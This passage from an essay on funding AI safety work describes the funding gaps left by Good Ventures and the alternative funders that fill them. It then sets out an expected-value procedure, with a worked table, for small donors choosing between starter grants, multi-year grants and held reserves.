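The rule covers only investments by Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, so it doesn't affect friendships, shared opinions, or Anthropic shares that Moskovitz or other donors own themselves. Elmore's complaint would therefore still apply, though it would be harder to base on Coefficient Giving's own finances.

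### Gaps that Good Ventures leaves

Some projects have little chance with the largest funder for reasons unconnected to AI companies. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on whether AI systems could be sentient, and other questions that would remain after people solve alignment
- organisations close to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI
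- many think tanks outside the United States that don't want to seem under an American funder's influence.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that its recommendations to outside donors were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. That estimate is partly about gaps like these. If it is right, $200,000 given to those recommendations does as much good as another $400,000 to $1 million from Good Ventures. But other funders have since filled some gaps better than others.

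Think tanks in Europe and Asia have gained most, because Astralis planned to raise about $100 million in 2026 and focuses on those regions. The German investor Jan Beckers has also committed €50 million over three to seven years, with no geographic limits. Projects on AI sentience have fewer funding options. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic funds AI welfare, but the web page for Longview's digital minds fund no longer works, and the Transformative AI Fund expects to spend little on the subject.

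A project that Good Ventures has rejected may still get money from the same fortune through another channel, as the rationalist organisations show. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million in the first round of Lightcone Commons, which the team behind LessWrong built and runs, as an individual funder who could choose his own evaluators.

### A procedure for early funders

Someone who funds a small project now should estimate how likely a larger funder is to adopt it, ignore it or harm it in a year or two. Rough probabilities are enough to choose between the main ways of giving.

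1. Estimate the chance of adoption. Success rates at open calls are a starting point, such as 6% at grantmaking.ai and 16% at the LTFF in 2020. A project that a careful donor has already picked out should do better. The estimate should be higher if a large funder has encouraged the project to apply, and much lower if the work falls in a category that the funder avoids.
2. Estimate the chance of harm. A large funder can help a rival to hire away the project's staff, or push the project to grow too fast or change its aims. It can also pay for an expansion and then disappear, as FTX did. Two-person projects are especially vulnerable because one departure can end them.
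3. Treat the remaining probability as the chance that larger funders will ignore the project.
4. Compare a starter grant, a multi-year grant and a starter grant with money held in reserve. Consider spending a little on finding a second funder as well.

Suppose a donor has $200,000, and a two-person group needs $100,000 a year to test AI models for hidden goals. The group will do 10 units of good in its first year and 20 in its second, because by then it will have learnt the work. Another project could do 12 units with $100,000 today, or 10 if it gets the money a year from now.

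If a large funder adopts the group, the work continues for several more years. Those later years produce 20 units more than the funder's money would have produced elsewhere. If the donor hasn't already paid for the second year, the large funder pays for that too, using money that would otherwise have produced 8 units. If a richer organisation hires away the group's lead researcher, the second year happens only if the donor has already paid for it, and it then produces only 5 units.

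The donor thinks there is a 40% chance of adoption, a 40% chance that larger funders ignore the group and a 20% chance of harm. Spending $10,000 on help with applications and introductions would raise the chance of adoption to 60% and lower the chance of being ignored to 20%, while the chance of harm would stay at 20%. The table gives the units of good from four plans. In the last two, the donor uses the reserve to fund the group's second year if larger funders ignore it, and otherwise gives the money to the other project.

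| Plan | Adopted | Ignored | Harmed | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter grant, with the rest to the other project now | 54 | 22 | 22 | 34.8 |
| Two-year grant | 50 | 30 | 15 | 35.0 |
| Starter grant and $100,000 reserve | 52 | 30 | 20 | 36.8 |
| Starter grant, $10,000 of help and $90,000 reserve | 51 | 28 | 19 | 40.0 |

Helping the group find a second funder is the best plan here because the donor's own money runs out after two years. Spending $10,000 on this help is worthwhile if it raises the chance of adoption by more than about 6 percentage points. The donor could simply pay someone to write up the first year's results. Lightcone Commons makes the search for a funder cheaper, since one application reaches many funders. BlueDot also offers to introduce the new projects it funds to Coefficient Giving and Longview.

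Without that option, the choice depends on the probabilities. If the chance of adoption is 80% and the other two outcomes are 10% each, the starter grant scores highest, at 47.6 units, compared with 46.6 for the reserve and 44.5 for the two-year grant. The donor can leave the second year to the large funder and support something else immediately.

A group campaigning for a pause might have a 5% chance of adoption, an 85% chance that larger funders ignore it and a 10% chance of harm. The starter grant then falls to 23.6 units, while the two-year grant gives 29.5 and the reserve gives 30.1. But a group that knows it has two years of money can sign a lease and hire people who wouldn't accept a one-year contract. If that makes its second year even 4% more productive, the two-year grant becomes the better choice. The longer grant may also make staff less likely to leave.

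A reserve works best if the group knows about it, because people who expect their funding to run out start looking for other jobs well before it does. But a large funder that learns of the reserve may leave the donor to fund the second year. The donor can reduce this risk by asking the group to apply elsewhere first and promising the second year's money only if those applications have failed by a fixed date.
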